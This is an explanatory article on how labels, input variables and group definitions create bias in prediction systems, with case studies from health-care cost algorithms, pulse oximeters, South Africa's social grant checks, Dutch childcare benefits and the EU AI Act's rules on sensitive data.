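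Average costs alone would have hidden the problem, because Black patients in the sample cost more than white patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540). Their costs were 12% higher, but they had 58% more chronic illnesses (an average of 1.90 against 1.20). An auditor looking only at selection rates might have concluded that the algorithm favored Black patients, because it selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. They made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off.

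Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many sicker patients the algorithm had passed over. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the gap but does not forecast what a better label would achieve, because the simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which could not have been known in advance.

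### Three labels for the same patients

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same data. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
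|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but all three found many of the costly and sick patients. The Black share of the group varied much more, nearly doubling from the first label to the last.

Care management programs exist partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this made cost a reasonable choice of label. But the programs save money by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget would therefore have had grounds to predict avoidable cost rather than total cost.

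Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each score band, at the rates the doctors had used, would have made that share 18.3%. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions in each band would have made it 26.9%.

After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams then kept the same inputs and training process but changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The test somewhat favored the new label because it measured success by health, which the index was designed to include.

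### What happened to such tools afterwards

On October 25, 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group about its product Impact Pro, the algorithm in the study. According to Government Technology, they told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. California's attorney general later began a statewide inquiry into racial bias in healthcare algorithms.

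Some newer models predict the use of care as well as its cost. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (2024) describes one for patients on Medicaid. Its developers compared error rates by race for predicted hospital and emergency visits. For cost, they compared predicted with observed spending in each group. The earlier algorithm would have passed that second check, so the check cannot rule out the bias found in 2019. How far the industry has come was still a topic in June 2026, when the health policy organization KFF interviewed Obermeyer for a podcast episode, *Is AI (Still) Biased?*

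### Diabetes diagnoses and blood tests

The label can also mislead when it looks like the outcome itself, as a diagnosis of diabetes does.

In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) compared two labels for diabetes, using interviews and blood tests from a US government health survey. Their sample had about 18,000 adults under 71, surveyed between 2011 and 2018. One label counted people as diabetic only if a doctor had ever diagnosed them, while the other also used the blood test.

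A model trained on doctors' diagnoses gave every group scores that were too low when the researchers checked them against the combined label. The error was greatest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though the model's inputs included race and ethnicity. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues think unequal access to healthcare is part of the reason. Black patients, for instance, tend to see primary care doctors less often than white patients with similar health.

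The researchers considered screening worthwhile for people whose risk of diabetes is above 1.5%. Suppose 2% of people in each of two groups have diabetes, and doctors have diagnosed 85% of the cases in one group and 70% in the other. A model that perfectly predicts diagnoses will put the risk at 1.7% in the first group and 1.4% in the second. Only the first group will get screening, although undiagnosed diabetes is more common in the second.

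### Knee X-rays and reported pain

In the diabetes study, a laboratory test was a better label than doctors' records. In research on knee arthritis, patients' own reports of their pain were the better label.

Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. Radiologists usually grade the damage on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which dates from the 1950s and was developed in white British populations. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage in the knee that the scale doesn't measure.

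Mullainathan's *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms* presents this knee-pain research alongside the health-cost study to show how much the choice of label matters. A model trained to reproduce radiologists' grades would have automated their judgment, including whatever they overlooked. Mullainathan and his colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict each knee's pain score from the X-ray, using about 25,000 images from 2,877 patients, and tested it on 1,295 other patients.

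On a 100-point pain scale, the average gap between Black patients and other patients (almost all white) was 10.6 points. Among knees with the same standard grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of it. Among knees with the same network score, the gap was 6.1 points, a reduction of 43%. The network's score also accounted for more of the gaps by income and education than the standard grade did.

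The network's score predicted pain better than the standard grade even within racial groups, which counts against the worry that it had learned to recognize a patient's race from the image and then predicted more pain for Black patients. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network's advantage over the standard grade in explaining the racial gap fell by about half.

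The label could affect who gets surgery, because patients with worse grades are more likely to have a knee replaced. If the network's score replaced the grade and the number of knees classed as severe stayed the same, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. Nobody has shown that those extra operations would help. The network's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the standard grade, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee the network was using.

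Laboratory measurements are therefore not always better labels than people's own reports. The advantage of both the blood tests and the pain scores was that the studies collected them from all participants, whether or not a doctor had thought it necessary.

### Testing whether a label fits its concept

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow tests from the social sciences, where researchers have long tried to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence. Reliability means that a measure gives similar results when the thing it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose official effectiveness score rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. Construct validity, which they divide into seven parts, means that a measure captures the intended concept.

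The table applies all of these tests to annual medical spending as a measure of the need for care.

| Test | Question | Spending as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Is the result stable if the concept has not changed? | Doubtful, since one operation can multiply a year's spending |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, sicker people generally cost more |
| Content validity | Does it cover the concept and nothing else? | No, it also reflects access to care |
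| Convergent validity | Does it agree with accepted measures of the concept? | Partly, it rises with the number of chronic illnesses |
| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid picking up other concepts? | No, it differs by race among equally ill patients |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts not used to build it? | Not equally, since the same predicted cost goes with worse health in Black patients |
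| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded beliefs about the concept? | Partly, it understates how much sicker Black patients are |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Sicker Black patients lose places to healthier white patients |

Jacobs and Wallach criticize the spending label on content, discriminant, predictive and consequential validity. As part of their evidence on discriminant validity, they note that only 18% of the patients selected were Black. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because Black patients made up about 12% of the sample. The difference in spending between equally ill patients is better evidence.

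*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (September 2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the cost label. It appears to contradict Jacobs and Wallach because the two papers are about different concepts. A check would approve spending as a measure of how much care people use, but spending fails as a measure of how much care they need. The tests are useful only after somebody has written down which concept the label is supposed to represent. They also set no threshold for passing, because Jacobs and Wallach regard validity as a matter of degree.

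### Labels that people assign

Some labels come from annotators, people whom a developer asks to judge each item, for example whether a comment is hateful. Developers often treat disagreement between annotators as random noise and take a majority vote. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat annotation as a measurement with several sources of error. In their basic model, the label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* is

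*Y*<sub>ijt</sub> = *μ*<sub>j</sub> + *β*<sub>j</sub> + *ρ*<sub>i</sub> + *σ*<sub>ijt</sub>

Here *μ* is the item's true label and *β* is error from the item itself. For example, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" leaves it unclear whether the bird or the cage can talk. *ρ* stands for the annotator's lasting tendencies, such as a lack of medical knowledge, and *σ* stands for temporary conditions such as tiredness.

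Each kind of error needs a different fix. A developer can rewrite unclear instructions, train or replace an annotator who keeps making the same mistake, and shorten shifts if annotators get tired. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all three kinds of error in a dataset where several people had judged whether one sentence followed from another.

Adding annotators does not help if they all share a prejudice. If every annotator reads a dialect as slightly more aggressive than it is, the error affects each comment written in that dialect and becomes part of *β*. Since *μ* and *β* both belong to the item, they cannot be separated using the labels alone, and perfect agreement among annotators would not show that they were right.

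Some questions may have no single right answer. Two people can reasonably disagree about whether a joke is offensive. Chew and colleagues therefore also have a version of the model in which the true label can differ between annotators, and a method for judging which version suits a task better. If the true label does differ between people, a majority vote mostly records the views of whichever group supplied the most annotators.

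Developers also use language models to do this rating, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to these automated judges.

### When a better label is hard to get

The main practical objection is that developers often have no better label. The diabetes comparison was possible only because a government survey had tested every participant's blood, and a hospital has no such results for patients who never came in. Other labels arrive too late. A clinic that wants to predict kidney failure over ten years must wait ten years for the outcome, and by then its treatments and patients may have changed.

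A replacement label can also be biased. The count of chronic conditions in the health-cost study depended on diagnoses, so it probably missed some illness among patients with less access to doctors. If so, the true gap between Black and white patients was larger than the study found. Measurements from devices can be biased too. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) notes that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, are systematically more accurate for some racial groups than for others.

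Obermeyer and colleagues argue that label bias is fixable. Companies already spend heavily on better labels for predicting what customers will buy, and the manufacturer of the algorithm they studied greatly reduced the bias without collecting any new kind of data. Their argument is good when the existing data include a better variable, but weaker when no such variable exists. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that there is rarely a perfect solution and that much depends on the data available. If the label cannot change, developers can still adjust the model's inputs, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) proposes.

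Labels can be compared without a large dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on the three labels from the health-cost study and reports that 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least biased label. A hospital could perhaps do something similar by thoroughly examining a small random sample of patients, which would cost far less than examining everyone.

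*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a problem that even complete and accurate records would not solve. In the 1990s, a neural network trained on records from Pittsburgh-area hospitals learned that pneumonia patients with asthma had a low risk of dying. Their risk was low because doctors treated them aggressively. A hospital that used the prediction to allocate beds would have sent home some of the patients who most needed that treatment.

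Doctors treating pneumonia patients needed to know what would happen if every patient got the same care, and no record contains that. Tal recommends estimating it with causal models and medical knowledge, much as scientists calibrating a thermometer work out what it would read without outside interference. This requires assumptions about how much the extra treatment helped, and doctors could test those assumptions properly only by withholding the treatment from some patients.

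## Defining and measuring the input variables

A model with a sound label can still treat a group badly because of its inputs. An instrument may measure one group less accurately than another. A definition may combine distinct things, so that the same number means something different for different groups. An input may also be accurate and clearly defined but reveal which group a person belongs to. A better instrument or definition won't fix that, so somebody has to decide whether the model should use the input at all.

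### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood absorbs the two kinds of light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so the device can estimate oxygen saturation from the ratio. Skin pigment also absorbs light. Were and colleagues attribute the devices' worse performance for Black patients largely to manufacturers' reliance on data from mostly white people.

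Sjoding and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests, which are more accurate. They studied Michigan hospital patients who were receiving extra oxygen, and looked at readings between 92% and 96%, which would reassure many doctors. The blood test showed dangerously low saturation, below 88%, for 88 of 749 such readings from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from white patients (3.6%). In a second dataset, from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

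Doctors order the blood test only for some patients, so these percentages may not apply to everyone. Part of the gap could also exist because more of the Black patients had low oxygen, since a device that is equally inaccurate for both groups misses more cases in the sicker one. But that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. According to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, reports of problems in people with darker skin go back nearly 40 years.

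Suppose a hospital's software alerts a nurse when a patient's blood oxygen reading falls below 92%, and the device reads three points too high for some patients. The software will alert a nurse for those patients only when their true saturation is below 89%. An auditor who has only the stored readings will find that the software applied the same threshold to everyone.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first warned about the problem in 2021, according to MedTech Dive. In January 2025 it published a draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), with new recommendations for testing and labeling. In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to test devices on more people with a range of skin tones and to check devices already on sale. It also promised to review a submission within about 30 days if new data supported a change of label and the device stayed the same.

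This guidance is not binding, and the FDA has not yet finalized it. In October 2026 the agency put the final version on its second-tier list for the coming fiscal year, which is for documents it will publish if it has the resources, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Voluntary guidance may not be enough anyway. Sleep Review described a research letter in the medical journal JAMA that reached the same conclusion and found that few manufacturers tested for skin-tone bias.

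Some companies have moved ahead without a final version. In July 2026 the FDA cleared a Philips sensor that the company promotes as accurate to 1.6 points across diverse skin tones, according to Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*. The figure is a root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. A buyer should ask for the figure for each skin tone, because a pooled figure can hide a difference between groups. If a device had an error of 1.4 points for 80% of test readings and 2.2 points for the other 20%, the pooled error would be about 1.6.

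### What counts as income in South Africa

Bank deposits may be a poor measure of income, even when they are recorded to the cent. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about $23) to adults aged 18 to 59 who cannot support themselves. The government introduced it in May 2020 and later limited it to people with no more than R624 a month in income or financial support. To apply this limit, the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checked applicants against government databases and asked their banks how much money had come in that month. If the two sources differed, SASSA used the bank's answer.

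The automated bank check counted every deposit as income. This included temporary loans and money that an applicant was holding for somebody else, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). If a woman earns R700 and sends R650 of it to her sister, both accounts show deposits of more than R624, even though the sisters have only R700 between them. Total deposits may be close to income for someone with a steady wage and a private account, but they are a less accurate measure for people who borrow small sums, share an account with relatives or pass money along.

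The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in court. The High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favor on January 23, 2025. Twala (2025) held in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* that "income" means money that a person regularly receives from work, business or investments. "Financial support" means other regular payments that benefit the recipient and that the recipient is legally entitled to. The court declared the bank and database checks invalid, along with the R624 threshold and the rule that people could apply only online.

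The National Treasury had defended the bank check as the most reliable evidence of a person's means, and warned that leaving out loans and gifts could raise the cost by up to R60 billion a year. Judge Twala considered such estimates speculative and concluded that the government was using the check to limit the number of recipients. But the court's definition also has a gap, because someone whose uncle chooses to send R5,000 every month would seem to have neither income nor financial support under it.

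The definition is also hard to automate. An editor's note in allAfrica's *Government ordered to "progressively increase" the grant and income threshold* says SASSA's system cannot separate regular income from one-off payments. In GroundUp's *Can the SRD grant court order be implemented?*, the institute proposed dropping the monthly sorting of deposits. Applicants would instead declare their income under oath, as people do for other grants, and SASSA could ask for documents such as three months of bank statements.

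The number of people the system wrongly rejected is hard to estimate. In *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025) surveyed 900 people below the poverty line who had gone without the grant in at least one of three months. On average, 76% of them met the criteria in a given month. This figure is not an error rate for all rejections, because the survey covered only poor people who had gone without the grant. The researchers also work for the institute that brought the case. People without internet access, bank accounts or identity documents were among those most at risk of exclusion, and gender and immigration status mattered too.

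The database checks had a different fault because they relied on out-of-date records. The applicants cited an estimate that outdated records caused 35% of eligible people to be rejected, but this figure was inferred from the age of the unemployment data and the rate at which people change jobs. According to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026), the applicants' lawyers also said at the appeal hearing that 99% of appeals against rejections failed. This is poor evidence that the rejections were correct, because the rules barred people from submitting new information when they appealed.

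The government took the ruling to the Supreme Court of Appeal, which heard the case on August 25, 2026. The court had not given judgment by November 25, as Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. About 8 million people currently receive the grant.

### Nationality in Dutch childcare benefits

*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a risk model that the Dutch tax authority used to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check by hand. The model learned from earlier claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and gave each new claim a risk score. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. The officials who reviewed high-scoring claims got no explanation of the scores.

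The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that were often large enough to ruin them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model influenced who came under scrutiny, but it was only part of the cause. Officials also applied the law so strictly that a small mistake could cost a family its entire benefit.

The citizenship variable sorted people by group, which was a problem even if the entry was correct for every applicant and meant the same thing for all of them. Past claims can't show whether foreign applicants' claims had more errors, because officials knew about errors mainly where somebody had looked for them. Even if they did have more errors, using citizenship as an input would burden people who had done nothing wrong. Suppose 3% of citizens' claims and 5% of other claims contained errors. Then 95% of the applicants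 without citizenship would have made correct claims, yet they would all face a higher chance of investigation because of other people's mistakes.

In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Officials had a legitimate reason to check foreign parents' residence status, because only those living in the country lawfully could receive the benefit. They could have used a variable for lawful residence without giving every foreigner a higher score.

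### When more inputs make a prediction worse

Model builders often include every input they have, assuming the model can ignore whatever doesn't help. This works if the recorded outcome differs from the outcome of interest only by random error. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, proves that this approach can fail under label bias.

One example is a tool that helps judges decide whether to detain someone before trial. Judges want to know whether the person will commit another crime, but the tool can only learn from arrests. In a hypothetical case, Ann and Ben each have two past arrests. Police make an arrest for half of all offenses in Ann's neighborhood and for a quarter in Ben's. People in both neighborhoods commit four offenses on average, and each person's number of future offenses is halfway between that average and their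 own number of past offenses.

| | Ann (heavy policing) | Ben (light policing) |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Offenses that lead to arrest | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 |
| Past offenses | 4 | 8 |
| Expected future offenses | 4 | 6 |
| Expected future arrests | 2 | 1.5 |

A model that uses only past arrests will give Ann and Ben the same score. If it also uses their neighborhoods, it will correctly predict more arrests for Ann, and the judge will wrongly conclude that she is more likely to offend. Adding neighborhood improves the model's predictions of arrests but makes it less accurate at predicting crime.

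The general rule is that a model builder should leave out an extra input if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, it is positively correlated with the recorded outcome and negatively correlated with the outcome of interest, or the reverse. In the example, among people with the same record, heavy policing goes with more future arrests but fewer future offenses.

The proof measures each model by its mean squared error, the average squared distance between its prediction and the outcome of interest *Y*. Let *X* be the other inputs, *Z* the extra one, and *Ŷ* the prediction of the recorded outcome from both. Then

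error with *Z* − error without *Z* ≥ −2 × average covariance of *Ŷ* and *Y* among people with the same *X*

When this covariance is negative, the right-hand side is positive, so the model with the extra input has the larger error. The rule about opposite signs follows if the prediction is linear in *Z*. The rule identifies inputs that certainly make predictions worse, but an input can pass and still do so, for instance if it is only weakly related to the outcome of interest.

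In practice, an analyst can calculate how neighborhood correlates with arrests, but not how it correlates with crimes that nobody recorded. So when Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the idea to 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county, they had to simulate the true offenses under various assumptions. In their stylized model, leaving out neighborhood helped when neighborhood had little effect on behavior, but not when the effect was strong.

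Outside research can make one assumption more plausible than another. A study in Seattle found that the concentration of police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did the same. Another study used mobile phone movements to estimate how often drivers were speeding, and found that police ticketed the same amount of speeding at different rates in different neighborhoods.

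Leaving out the neighborhood doesn't make the prediction right, either. Ann and Ben would get the same score, even though Ben is more likely to offend. A model could rank them correctly only if it included data on how often offenses lead to arrest in each neighborhood.

### The dispute over race as an input

Many researchers want to remove race from medical prediction tools. As Coots, Linn and colleagues explain in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, these researchers argue that including race makes it look like a biological fact and encourages doctors to treat patients differently because of it. For example, a standard formula for kidney function used a race correction that delayed referrals for Black patients.

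Removing race from the inputs leaves its proxies in place. Suppose the recorded outcome occurs in 10% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size, and a model's only input is which of two districts each person lives in. The first group makes up 80% of the first district, and the second group makes up 80% of the second. The model will predict a rate of 12% in the first district and 18% in the second. Average scores will then be 13.2% for the first group and 16.8% for the second, so a single proxy preserves more than a third of the original gap.

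Removing race can also discard useful information. Black men have the highest rates of lung cancer among men in the United States, which researchers attribute to factors such as differences in access to care and exposure to carcinogens. Risk models rarely measure these factors directly, so race partly stands in for them. Coots and colleagues note that the American Thoracic Society recommends supplementing the usual screening guidelines with risk models that include race, partly to find more high-risk patients from minority groups.

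Another argument for including race is that it can correct for inputs that are less complete for one group. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (2024), Zink and colleagues tested this by predicting colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults, about two-thirds of them Black and the rest white. A family history of cancer is an important risk factor, but Black participants were less likely to know whether they had one and less likely to report one, as Madhusoodanan recounts in *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity*. Yet Black participants developed cancer more often during the study.

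The researchers used half the data to build one model with race as an input and one without, then tested both on the other half. The model with race predicted cancer better among Black participants. The model without race underestimated their risk and placed fewer of them in the high-risk group, so a clinic using that model would have recommended screening to fewer of them.

An invented example shows how the correction works. In each of two groups of 10,000 people, 2,000 have a family history of a cancer. Their risk of the cancer is 5%, and everyone else's is 1%. Doctors have recorded 90% of the family histories in group A but only 50% in group B.

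| People with no recorded family history | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly without one | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Have one that nobody recorded | 200 | 1,000 |
| Expected cancers | 90 | 130 |
| Actual risk | 1.10% | 1.44% |

A model without the group variable will give all of these people a risk of about 1.28%, so a clinic that screens people above 1.3% will screen none of them. A model that includes the variable will recommend screening for those in group B, even though the two groups have the same underlying risk. The recommendation changes because group membership indicates how reliable a blank in the file is.

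This correction raises the estimate for everyone in group B without a recorded family history, even people who know they have none. Zink told Madhusoodanan that race adjustment might be unnecessary for a patient who is sure of their family history, or in a dataset known to be reliable. A correction learned from one hospital's records may also be wrong for another hospital, or for the same hospital once it keeps better records. It also depends on the race entries, which are often wrong or missing.

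Zink and colleagues found that a reported family history predicted cancer better for white participants than for Black participants, which fits their explanation that the race variable corrected for incomplete family histories. But a race variable absorbs any difference that the other inputs miss, and the study does not rule out that Black participants also had a higher risk for other reasons. The model would predict equally well in either case, but if doctors took better histories, that would fix only a problem with the records.

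Developers can instead measure the factors that race stands in for. Were and colleagues cite a model of hospital deaths that became more accurate for Black patients when researchers added information such as income, education and location. A clinic could also ask about family history again and record "don't know" separately from "no". This costs more and takes longer than adding a race variable, and a patient whose relatives never saw a doctor may not have a better answer. Were and colleagues suggest including race only when it makes the model fairer and the developers understand what it represents in their data.

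Whether to include race also depends on the label. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, Black defendants will tend to have more future arrests but fewer future offenses than other defendants with the same arrest records. Under Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule, a model trained on arrests should therefore leave race out. In the colorectal study, the recorded outcome was a cancer diagnosis, which is much closer to the outcome of interest. Even if doctors missed some cancers in Black patients, race would probably be correlated in the same direction with diagnosed and actual cancer, so the rule gives no reason to remove race.

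## Defining the groups to compare

An auditor checking whether a model treats racial groups differently has to sort people by race, even if the model does not use race. Race entries are often wrong or missing, so the auditor must first decide how to assign people to groups.

### Self-reports, observers and inference

An auditor can ask people which group they belong to, have observers judge it, or infer it from other data. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) compares these methods. Self-reports are probably the most accurate, but many people don't answer. Observers can label everyone, but paying them is expensive, and some characteristics, such as sexuality, don't show in a photograph. Inference is cheap and therefore common, but it is the most prone to error.

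Which answer counts as correct depends on the kind of discrimination the auditor is looking for. A recruiter who rejects an application because of the name on it has never seen which box the applicant ticked on a form. If some of the people this recruiter takes for Black describe themselves as white, an auditor who relies on their own descriptions will probably understate the gap. Hanna and colleagues adapt a table by the sociologist Wendy Roth that matches measures of race to the subjects they suit. Some of its entries are:

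| Measure | How researchers get it | Suitable subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Self-classification | The person ticks a box on a form | Disease rates, population change |
| Observed race, from appearance | An observer decides at first sight | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
| Observed race, after contact | An observer also considers accent, language or surname | Discrimination in jobs and housing |
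| Reflected race | The person says how others usually see them | Perceived discrimination |
| Physical appearance | An observer or instrument records skin color or other features | Discrimination, policing, health care |

Software that analyzes faces works only from the image, so researchers who test it often group people by skin tone. Hanna and colleagues approve of this but warn against equating skin tone with race.

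The options on a form also affect which group a person is counted in. In 1977 the US government set a standard list of five groups, which companies and schools also adopted. A 1997 revision made Hispanic an ethnicity instead of a race and let people choose more than one race. The Florida records behind the COMPAS dispute still list Hispanic as a race, so a defendant who is both Black and Hispanic appears under only one of the two. Moving such defendants to the other group could change both groups' error rates.

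### Race as a set of social relations

Hanna and colleagues mainly argue that race is a set of relations between people and institutions, but that fairness research treats it as a fixed attribute of a person, like a blood type. Governments drew racial categories for their own purposes and kept redrawing them. From 1790 the United States limited naturalization to "free white" people, so courts had to decide who was white, and lawyers cited Iranians both for and against other people's claims to be white. Census interviewers decided which race to record until 1960, after which people chose for themselves.

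Race is still real, because institutions treat people according to it. Hanna and colleagues therefore oppose dropping it as a variable. They also reject a proposal to replace it with categories that a program derives from patterns such as segregation.

Race can influence a decision, but a decision may also influence how people describe their race, which changes how an auditor should interpret a gap between racial groups. Research cited by Hanna and colleagues suggests that people who lose a job or go to prison may become more likely to describe themselves as belonging to a darker-skinned group, and that people whose incomes rise may become less likely to do so. If an auditor uses the race that people reported on a form after an arrest, the arrest may have affected their answers. It is safer to use an entry from before the decision.

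The argument also shifts attention from the people in a group to how institutions treat them. For example, Richardson and colleagues' review of police misconduct found serious problems in the data used for predictive policing without comparing any model's scores by race.

Hanna and colleagues want researchers to report who assigned racial categories, and how and why, and to collect several measures of race if possible. One study they cite compared five ways of categorizing people by race and found a different pattern of inequality with each.

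Hanna and colleagues also object to criteria such as equal error rates, because these treat groups as interchangeable and leave out the history between them. This is a better argument against defining fairness as equal rates than against measuring the rates, and they accept comparisons that only describe how results differ.

### Small and overlapping groups

A broad category can hide a disadvantaged group inside it. Andrus and Villeneuve mention efforts to split up the category "Asian American and Pacific Islander" in health and education data for this reason. Groups also overlap, and a problem may affect only people who belong to two of them. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of the four combinations below and refuses these shares:

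| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Group B | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| All | 15% | 15% | 15% |

An auditor who compares refusal rates between groups A and B, and then between men and women, will find no gap, even though the lender refuses men in B twice as often as men in A.

Splitting the data further soon leaves too few people in each group. Five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 2,000 applicants would give an average of 50 in each. If the true refusal rate is 15% everywhere, the observed rate in a group of 50 could easily be anywhere from 5% to 25% by chance. Testing each of the 40 groups at the usual 5% significance level would produce about two false alarms.

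When groups are small, auditors can pool several years of data or decide in advance which combinations of traits matter most. Some rules also let them leave small groups out. New York City, for example, requires audits of hiring software but lets auditors exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids noisy figures, but the audit then doesn't show how the software treats those people. Andrus and Villeneuve suggest interviews and other small studies, which can reveal unequal treatment without a large sample.

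### Why the data are often missing

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating by race, but Regulation B, which implements it, generally bars them from collecting applicants' race except for mortgages, where another law requires it (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). A car lender therefore has to avoid racial discrimination without knowing its customers' race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) notes an exception that lets lenders ask applicants to volunteer their race if the information cannot affect the decision and serves only to check compliance.

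Companies also have their own reasons not to ask customers for demographic data. Customers may find the question suspicious, and a company that discovers discrimination without a plan to fix it may become easier to sue. Andrus and Villeneuve report that most legal teams advise against collecting the data unless the law requires it.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so auditors can compare men with women more easily than they can compare ethnic groups.

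An exception in Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally let providers, the companies that develop AI systems, process special categories of data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in "high-risk" systems. Many systems for hiring, credit and public benefits are high-risk.

In July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a. The exception now also covers organizations that use high-risk systems, called deployers, and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A city that buys a tool for scoring permit applications could therefore test it for ethnic bias even if the tool is not high-risk.

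The standard of strict necessity remains, although the first proposal was looser. A summary on IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments, says the proposal allowed the processing "with the appropriate safeguards". The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the strict standard in January 2026. Parliament then reinstated it, according to Mondaq's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments to the AI Act*.

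An organization that uses the exception must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, and the organization documents it.
- No other party receives or gets access to the data.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
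- Its records explain why the processing was necessary.

These conditions protect people but may make independent audits harder, because an outside auditor could count as another party. Once the data are deleted, nobody can repeat the test on them. The exception also lets an organization use the data but doesn't provide them, and the new part doesn't require anyone to look for bias. The GDPR may also change. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of articles on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that EU member states agreed their position on a separate data law in October 2026.

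### Whether to collect the data

Andrus and Villeneuve acknowledge that nearly all methods for detecting algorithmic discrimination require data on which groups people belong to. Without such data, companies tend to release a system, learn from individual complaints that it discriminates, and patch it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US health authorities asked for patients' race, but many state and local agencies left it out, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were.

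But the same data can expose people to harm. Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay men, passed users' HIV status to analytics firms, and far fewer users disclosed their status once they found out about this. US immigration authorities bought phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. As Andrus and Villeneuve point out, knowing the immigration status of some people can help an agency track many others who never shared theirs. A company that controls both the data and the definition of fairness can also adjust its system until it looks fair, without improving how it treats anyone.

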